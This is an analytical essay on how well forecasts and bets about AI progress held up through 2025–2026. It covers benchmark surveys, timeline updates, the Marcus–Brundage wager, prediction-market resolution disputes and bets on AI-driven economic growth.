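The worst error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Many participants thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on it because doing so would attract scrutiny. Others described how hard the tasks were but did not extend the trend in scores.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, so the combined median fell between the two. Late respondents also knew about one of the year's largest jumps before they made their forecasts.

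A little over a third of participants also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the true score, so they were about as wide as they should have been. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because all the ranges for a given test were judged against the same result.

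The tournament's organisers have found larger errors in a broader group. Their Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly collects forecasts from over 330 computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

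In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. One reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved three between them, although no single model had solved more than one. AI capability therefore rose less than the score did, but still far more than the panel expected.

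The panel made a similar error about software tasks in spring 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes.

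Belief in rapid progress does not appear to explain why the AI Digest's participants did better. Within that survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the test results slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, though the difference was well within the range of chance. The AI Digest's participants also faced different tests from the other group and had the news about o3, so the comparison does not show that either group is better at forecasting.

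### Mathematics

Mathematics has produced some of the largest surprises. In August and September 2025, the expert panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

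Forecasts varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Optimists noted that the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. They also thought mathematics suited AI because a computer can check the answers. Sceptics quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. They argued that the problems needed new concepts, while AI could only apply known techniques, and cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years.

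On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations that develop the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement.

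This one result doesn't prove that the median was badly calibrated. Someone who had said 50% would have given the actual outcome five times the probability that the median expert did, an advantage of about 2.3 bits. The two computing forecasts were also too low, which makes the case against the panel stronger. The experts who estimated in 2022 the chance of Olympiad gold made the same kind of mistake, as did Daniel Litt in his bet about research papers.

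The sceptics' base rate measured how often people solved these problems without AI, so it could not show how quickly they would solve them with a new tool. Bryan Caplan's base rate had failed in a similar way in his bet about exams.

Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's mathematical ability. The rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and the award, and many sceptics thought this made the 2027 date almost impossible to meet. Someone who expected AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 could still have given a low probability if they believed the question required an official award.

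### Practical use

AI companies' revenue was the largest surprise in the AI Digest survey. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the participants' 80% ranges contained it, so participants were overconfident.

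The survey caused part of this error. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains less than a quarter of the $14.4 billion error. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose to about 4.8 times its starting level.

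Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey but made almost the same mistake, predicting about $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating nearly every test score but greatly underestimating revenue. The FrontierMath forecast was the exception, because Cotra made it about a week before o3.

This group's underestimate of revenue is surprising, because its members were more likely than most people to think that AI would transform the economy, and so to expect strong sales. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do better on tests than on revenue because there is more good data to extrapolate from. This seems plausible, and it would also explain why the starting figure mattered so much.

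Revenue does not directly measure how much work AI does for customers. Studies of how much AI speeds up programmers disagree widely. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was probably too low, because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about four times in April 2026. They might have overestimated it, but they also had access to better models.

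A forecast of how much AI will speed up programming is hard to score even after the deadline, because two careful people could disagree by a factor of three about the size of the speedup so far.

### Social effects

Forecasters expected the public to become much more worried about AI. Before the survey, around 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median participant expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the result was about 0.6%. Some forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would attract attention.

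Epoch AI warns against reading too much into this. Participants may have chosen a small round number. The poll also asks only for the single most important problem, so AI could become much more prominent, with many people ranking it fourth or fifth, without changing the result.

The survey also asked about risk, using OpenAI's scale for rating the dangers of its own models. Participants gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act on their own would do the same. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, but that happened too. Many had correctly argued that AI would struggle to devise new threats, but they overlooked that a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to people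 with only basic training. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

These ratings describe what a model could help someone do, so they are closer to capability claims than to severity claims. A rise from medium to high does not mean anyone was harmed. Only the question about public concern measured an effect on society, specifically on attitudes.

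The expert panel's forecast of AI's overall effects has a deadline of 2040. It uses a scale devised by Nate Silver, the election forecaster, that ranks technologies by importance. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. By spring 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", like electricity. A median forecast of when a particular invention will arrive can be checked once it does, but people may argue for decades about whether AI was as important as electricity.

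### Faster or slower than expected

Some forecasters have tried to grade the overall speed of AI progress instead of individual results. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superhuman. The forecasters later clarified that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

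In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its *AI 2027* scenario. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If progress that took six months in the scenario took a year in reality, the pace was 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports an overall pace of about 65%.

The individual results varied a lot:

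- **Software tests:** The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had its leading company reaching that value in June.
- **Computing power:** Growth was mostly on pace, although no company seemed to have done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5.

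The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined these results. They first averaged within each category, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and the median would have been 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures because seven predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important than the other measures.

This group concluded that its scenario had predicted much faster progress than actually occurred, although people who score their own predictions are often generous. It was more lenient with claims that had no numbers. For example, the scenario said that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs, and the graders judged the passage "fairly accurate" even though they doubted that this was common.

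Progress then moved closer to the scenario's pace. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90% of that pace. The scenario's worst numerical error was about public attention, which the AI Digest's participants had also got wrong. In the scenario, China also merged its AI projects and concentrated on acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but according to the same update, this did not seem to have happened.

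Cotra reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, after checking a set of predictions from January. In each of five areas, Cotra had chosen one task that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
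| Playing games | Match a ten-year-old at a game like Pokémon | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
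| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguable |

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. It was well ahead in mathematics and a bit ahead in games, but roughly on schedule in logistics and video. It was arguable whether AI had reached the journal paper milestone, because it had found enough important proofs, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone.

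The 30% to 50% figure is an impression that the table alone would not justify. If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it could do two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. That is a fast start, but the final count could still match the forecast exactly. Cotra also warned that tasks that are easy to specify are often easier for AI, so such milestones may make progress look faster than it is.

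AI progress can be slower than one forecast and faster than another in the same year. *AI 2027* described an unusually fast path, while Cotra gave her personal best guess. The two gradings also covered different periods. The low score for *AI 2027* was mostly for 2025, and both Cotra and the *AI 2027* team found that progress had sped up by the following summer.

### Public predictions that overshot

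People whose short-range AI predictions make headlines have more often overestimated progress. In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At the start of 2026, Cotra was still fairly sure that no AI could organise a child's birthday party.

A yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, found that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 had overestimated AI's abilities. It also noted that its sample was biased, because someone who expects an unremarkable year has little reason to announce it. The reviewer chose the predictions by hand, so the review can't show how often AI experts in general make this mistake.

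The surveys avoid this problem by putting the same questions to everyone, including people who expect little to change. This may be why the expert panel underestimated AI while the public predictions overestimated it over the same period. The panel's members are also less likely to be raising money or promoting a product. But the surveys have their own selection effect, because the organisers choose the questions. Many of the questions are about new tests that AI still does badly on, so scores have a lot of room to rise.

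### How far apart current timelines are

The expert panel and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, now differ by decades about when the most powerful systems will arrive. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when an AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

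The 2050 date assumes that the system arrives this century. Without that assumption, the panel's numbers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. The question also asked panellists to predict what other panellists would agree on, so some may have allowed extra time for the others to be convinced. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute has already had to revise one report that handled this kind of question wrongly.

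In November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would be more capable than the one the panel forecast, and the project expects it much sooner. The project also thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

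During 2025, when progress fell behind the scenario, the group became less confident of an early date. In the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August 2026, his median was November 2027.

The largest change followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance. They said they published quickly because the matter was urgent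 and that their analysis might contain errors.

The panel answered before that report and before AI's mathematical results of the summer and autumn, so its members would probably give earlier dates now. But new evidence can't explain most of the gap, because in April 2026, before the panel's survey began, Kokotajlo already expected AI to automate coding by mid-2028.

The disagreement may be less about how fast test scores will rise than about how well the tests reflect real work. Epoch AI points to the difference between Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's creators, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AGI is decades away. A person can expect rapid progress on tests and still hold Erdil's view if they think the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. RE-Bench problems, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge amounts of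 existing code and many tasks at once. Someone with this view would not be surprised by high scores, so high scores alone should do little to change their mind.

The two groups' records don't settle the matter either. The panel's medians were too low on both computing tests and on the Millennium Prize, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Its creators were then surprised by how quickly AI was speeding up research.

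The AI Futures Project's forecast has the earlier deadline, the start of 2028, but the outcome may not provide much evidence. Suppose the project gives the superhuman system a 50% chance of arriving by then and a sceptic gives it 2%. Its arrival would favour the project by 25 to 1, but its absence would favour the sceptic by only about 2 to 1 (98% against 50%). If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development before then, its absence will not count against the forecast.

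## How wording and judges decide who wins

When the AI Futures Project's deadline passes at the start of 2028, someone will have to decide whether an AI system is better than top experts at "virtually all tasks". To bet on a broad view like this, people have to turn it into resolution criteria by choosing a measure, a threshold, a deadline, a rule about evidence and a judge, and each choice can leave out part of what they were arguing about.

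### From a broad claim to exact terms

To bet on an idea such as AGI, people have to define it as something they can observe. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records that he defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does. The definition is fairly objective, but a program could meet it and still be useless at most jobs.

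Different criteria can also produce different dates. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave AGI an even chance of arriving before 2028, while Metaculus forecasters gave it an even chance of arriving before mid-2030. *Forecasting AGI* notes that the two sites used different criteria. They also have different users, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

A measure can also respond to events it wasn't meant to capture. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash by the revenue of three prominent AI companies. One condition is that Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. The bettor who expects no crash gives himself about a 4% chance of losing, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, which would have little to do with the AI market.

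A high score threshold makes a bet risky when the test contains faulty questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the likely error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%. A bet that required a score of 97% might never pay out, even if an AI could solve every valid problem.

Deadlines can also be ambiguous. A trader in Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released* asked whether AGI released on 1 July 2027 would count as "by" 2027. The market's creator replied that it would not, because "by" meant "before". The other reading would have extended the deadline by a year.

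An evidence rule can make a bet depend on what people choose to publish. Matthew Barnett pointed out on Manifold that his milestone bet could depend on whether people kept reporting scores on the tests he had listed. Similarly, Martin Rees lost to Steven Pinker because the health agencies named in the bet's terms said nothing.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage leaves much more to its judges. Marcus is a scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years and expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

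- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same with a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
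- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is:

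20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.909, or about 91%

If Brundage was betting to win, he thought AI had at least a 91% chance of managing eight tasks. Marcus's side of the bet implies only that he put the chance at 91% or lower, and the two men asked readers in a note not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They also pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. An early forecast from 54 participants on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

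### The chance of eight out of ten

Brundage cannot win without at least one of the three prize-calibre tasks, because there are only seven others. Suppose that each of those seven has a 95% chance of success, each prize-calibre task has a 30% chance, and all ten are independent. (These numbers are only an illustration.) AI could then reach eight in three ways:

| Successes among the other seven | Prize-calibre successes needed | Calculation | Probability |
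|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | At least 1 | 0.698 × 0.657 | 0.459 |
| 6 | At least 2 | 0.257 × 0.216 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.041 × 0.027 | 0.001 |

In the top row, 0.698 is 0.95⁷, the chance that all seven other tasks succeed, and 0.657 is 1 − 0.7³, the chance that at least one prize-calibre task succeeds. The rows add up to about 52%. If the seven other tasks were certain to succeed, the total would rise only to 66%. With those seven at 95%, each prize-calibre task would need a chance of about 73% for Brundage to break even.

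But the tasks probably aren't independent. An AI that can write an outstanding novel can probably write a good screenplay, and a judge who is hard to impress with one may be hard to impress with the other. If the three prize-calibre tasks always succeeded or failed together, Brundage would have one chance instead of three, and his overall probability of winning would fall to about 30%.

Weaker correlation has a smaller effect. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each prize-calibre task has a 50% chance of success if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Each task's average chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least eight successes falls from 52% to 47%.

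Correlation among the seven other tasks would help Brundage, because he needs nearly all of them. If those seven always succeeded or failed together while the prize-calibre tasks stayed independent, his chance of winning would rise to 62%. But if one factor, such as the overall pace of AI progress, alone determined the results of all ten, his chance would be 30% again. So two people could agree on the probability of every task and still differ by a factor of two on Brundage's chance of winning.

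### What the judges will have to decide

The published terms name no judges. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on a panel, and the terms include no fallback if they can't. The judges will have "broad discretion" and may consult anyone and take months to decide. They will need that freedom because AI could write a "Pulitzer-caliber" book without winning a Pulitzer Prize, and "reliably" and "engaging" have no agreed thresholds. The judges may also consider how general the systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

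A task can also count as a success even if nobody has done it. The bettors wanted to know what would be technically feasible at a modest cost, which they suggested could mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Brundage therefore can't lose just because no company saw a profit in AI-written obituaries. But the judges must then decide what an untested system could have done, which would be very hard for a Nobel-calibre discovery.

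Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* has a similar rule. If nobody runs a suitable test, the market settles at its creator's estimate of the probability that an existing AI could have succeeded with four months of engineering. The creator has promised not to trade in it. The market can pay out a fraction, whereas Marcus and Brundage's judges have to name a winner.

The mathematics task has changed since the bet began. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who later lost his bet with Tamay Besiroglu, raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had proposed the task. A later note limits it to proofs that rely only on theorems and definitions in formal libraries, or within some number of extra pages of them, which Marcus and Brundage had not yet set. The AI has to succeed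 on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

The limit on the proofs probably removes the hardest part of the task. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading AI models on 341 such translation tasks. Their success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether they could build the definitions and intermediate results that the library lacked. But 20 out of 20 is a demanding standard, since an AI with an independent 95% chance of success on each paper would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

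The bet is still open in late 2026. On 2 September, Marcus (2026), one of the bettors, wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That count looks too low for mathematics. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, reports that an AI system translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in September. A human project with a five-year grant of about £934,000 had aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s.

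In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Armstrong (2026) describes formalizing a 145-page paper with collaborators and AI in about 36 hours. Armstrong wrote in October that such work had gone from possible to easy in six months. People chose to report these examples, so they don't show that AI could succeed on 20 out of 20 papers.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude announced in November would be harder for the judges, who would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a "scientific" discovery and whether a search guided by a mathematician had "little or no human involvement".

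### "Architects of AI"

Prediction-market traders had a similar argument about a single phrase. On 11 December 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year (Catalini, 2025, *Time names ‘Architects of AI’ as its 2025 Person of the Year*). AI itself had been the favourite. On Robinhood's *TIME's Person of the Year for 2025?*, a contract that paid a dollar if "AI" won had cost 54 cents.

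The two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both ruled that "AI" had lost. Traders had spent more than $6 million on "AI" on Polymarket alone, according to 404 Media. Some of the losers pointed out that the winning title contained "AI". Kotaku's *Prediction Market Gamblers Can’t Believe They Just Lost A $20 Million Bet* reports that one of the magazine's two covers showed "AI" in huge letters, with the full phrase in a corner.

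The rulings were still reasonable. *Time*'s editor in chief credited the "individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI", according to TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year*. Kalshi had explained in its contract that even a win for ChatGPT would not count as a win for "AI", because the two are linked but not synonymous. Traders who correctly expected the magazine to celebrate the AI boom had misjudged the wording.

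The markets did not agree about the people on the cover, such as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive:

| Market | "AI" | Jensen Huang | Rule applied to Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Lost | Won | Someone pictured on the cover as part of the winning group counts |
| Polymarket | Lost | Lost | *Time* must name the person explicitly |
| Manifold | Lost | Paid about 12% | The judge treated him as one of eight winners |

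Struct's *Will Elon Musk be Time's Person of the Year for 2025?* gives Polymarket's rule, and the judge on Manifold's *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* explained the split there. A share in Huang on Kalshi was therefore a bet on a broader event than one on Polymarket, so it was a mistake to treat the two prices as estimates of the same probability.

Polymarket has since changed its rules. Sam Altman, another of the people pictured, would have won in 2025 under the new ones, according to Struct's *Time Person of the Year 2026*. In separate bets on whether the winner would be human, the markets also disagreed about "You", the magazine's choice in 2006. Kalshi classed it as a non-human concept and Polymarket classed it as human, according to Struct's *Will Time's Person of the Year for 2025 be a human?*.

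### Winning on the letter

The Time traders lost although their broader prediction was nearly right. Someone can also win under the exact terms while the underlying claim remains undecided. Pinker won his bet even though he leaned towards the explanation that would have made Rees right. Kevin Kelly beat Kirkpatrick Sale largely because the word "convergence" required three disasters at once. Barnett conceded his milestone bet partly to avoid winning on a technicality.

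Marcus could win even if, by the end of 2027, AI can do the other seven tasks and much of the world's office work. If the judges found its novels and screenplays merely good and its discoveries too dependent on human help, AI would fall one task short of the eight it needs, though many people would say that AGI had arrived. When the bet began, one reader of the terms argued that these tasks demand more than ordinary human ability, since hardly any humans can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

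The bettors agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but not that seven would be strong evidence against it. A clear win for Brundage would therefore reveal more about their disagreement than a narrow win for Marcus. Brundage could also technically win if the judges ruled that several tasks no AI had done were feasible for AI. The result would then depend largely on the judges' opinions about AI, and the bet was supposed to test such opinions.

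### Numbers or judges

When a bet has numerical criteria, two strangers can check the result and get the same answer. Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon argued for years about scarcity, but they easily agreed on who owed money on their bet. Numerical criteria also give the loser less room to dispute the result, and they let forecasters extrapolate from past trends.

However, a number can become a worse measure once people try to raise it. Epoch AI notes that many AI companies optimise their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, so a high score partly reflects that effort. There is also no existing test that measures whether a book deserves a Pulitzer.

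Human judges can consider what the bettors meant and handle events nobody foresaw. *Erin Lockwood parses the confusion over the winning bets* compares prediction markets with credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Banks write these contracts in great detail, but when Greece changed the terms of its bonds in 2012, a committee still had to decide whether this counted as a default. Lockwood, a political scientist, argues that no market can do without such judgement, even one advertised as a "truth machine".

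Judges can also be wrong or have something to gain from their rulings. Scott Alexander wrongly declared victory in his image bet almost three years before its deadline. The judge of Manifold's Time market did not know whether the ruling would earn them a profit, and promised to put any profit into the next year's market. Polymarket lets holders of a digital token vote on disputes, while Kalshi has no formal procedure for resolving them, according to Lockwood.

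Careful procedures reduce these problems but take more work. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. About 30 expert referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each answer, and the organisers published the referees' reports. Even experts may not produce an exact count of correct answers. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in an earlier round got "six or seven" of ten problems right, which would not have settled a bet that required seven.

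Some forecasters combine the two methods. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, asks whether an AI will be able to enforce the chess rule that a player who touches a piece must move it. Evaluators have to agree that the system is about as reliable as a careful human. It should also miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. The evaluators can use these thresholds to judge reliability, but they still have to decide which cases are ambiguous.

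AI models can now do some of the judging. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how two models, Fable and Sol, did much of the scoring for a set of predictions about AI. Using models as judges is cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that misjudges what good work looks like could make the same mistake as both contestant and judge.

Marcus and Brundage had good reason to use human judges, since most of their tasks are about quality, but choosing the judges late is risky. Neither man could know in December 2024 which judges would favour him, but each may have a good idea by the end of 2027, when they will have to agree on the panel.

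## Wagers on AI's effects on growth, jobs and markets

Several people have used official statistics on growth and employment to bet on what AI will do to the economy. Marcus and Brundage need judges for their bet because no such statistics exist for the quality of novels. The economic bets are about AI's effects rather than its skills. An AI can pass an economics exam without changing much, but most people would almost certainly notice if output per person rose by 15% in a year.

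AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI would add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Most of the bets are still open, so for now their terms are more informative than their results.

### Growth of 15% in a year

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about explosive growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records what they and three others agreed. One side wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The wager consists of three separate bets:

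| Expects fast growth | Stake | Does not | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so its break-even probability is 20% (60,000/300,000). The amounts will rise with consumer prices, and nobody has put money in escrow.

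The bettors compare GDP per person in each quarter with the highest level recorded at least a year before, rather than with the same quarter a year earlier. Moll posted this rule during the negotiations. Suppose a recession cuts GDP per person from 100 to 85, and a year later it is back at 100. The ordinary year-on-year comparison would show growth of 17.6%, although people are no richer than before the recession. Under Moll's rule, growth is zero.

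MacAskill posted a clause requiring the bettors to divide output by the number of humans, even if official statistics count AI systems as part of the population. This protects his side of the bet because otherwise, if AI doubled the country's output and statisticians counted one AI system for every human, the official figure per person would not change.

The threshold is so high that the fast-growth side would lose even if GDP per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, reaching about two and a half times its starting level (1.14⁷ ≈ 2.5). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Ho would win at nearly any rate in that range.

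Moll does not doubt that AI will become very capable. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves "extremely bullish" about its abilities and accept that standard economic theory allows explosive growth. Adding machines normally brings smaller and smaller gains because there are too few workers to use them, but this limit disappears if machines can do the workers' jobs. Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years would nevertheless require five things at once:

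- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy
- people keep spending heavily on the things it automates
- firms invest and there are customers for the output
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value
- AI also automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If these were independent, each would need a probability of about 72.5% for all five to hold 20% of the time. They probably aren't, because an AI that automates research would also make rapid automation elsewhere more likely. That link would make fast growth more likely than the figure obtained by multiplying the five separate probabilities.

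Moll and Imas think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline and point out that even that would be a huge change. At 4.7% a year, an economy doubles in 15 years. At 16.6%, it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme one. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

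Alex Tabarrok, who called a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side was bullshitting here and that he would side with Moll. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relays an account in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since joined MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson has joined Moll, and Moll's stake has doubled to $80,000.

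Matthew Barnett made two similar bets in 2023, also at 4:1, against Ted Sanders and Bryan Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives both sets of terms. Barnett wins the bet with Caplan if world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by the start of 2043. He can also win the bet with Sanders if energy consumption passes the same threshold. Barnett argued that software is easy to copy, so an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Caplan replied that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and asked how output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. But 130% of the previous peak is a rise of only 30%. Caplan may have been exaggerating for effect, or he may have thought he was betting against a much less likely outcome than the one in the written terms.

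### Feast or famine

Barnett's bets with Caplan and Sanders pay out only if AI makes the economy boom. Holden Karnofsky suspected that AI would change the world economy dramatically but was undecided whether the change would be good or bad, so he needed a bet that covered both. Caplan expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

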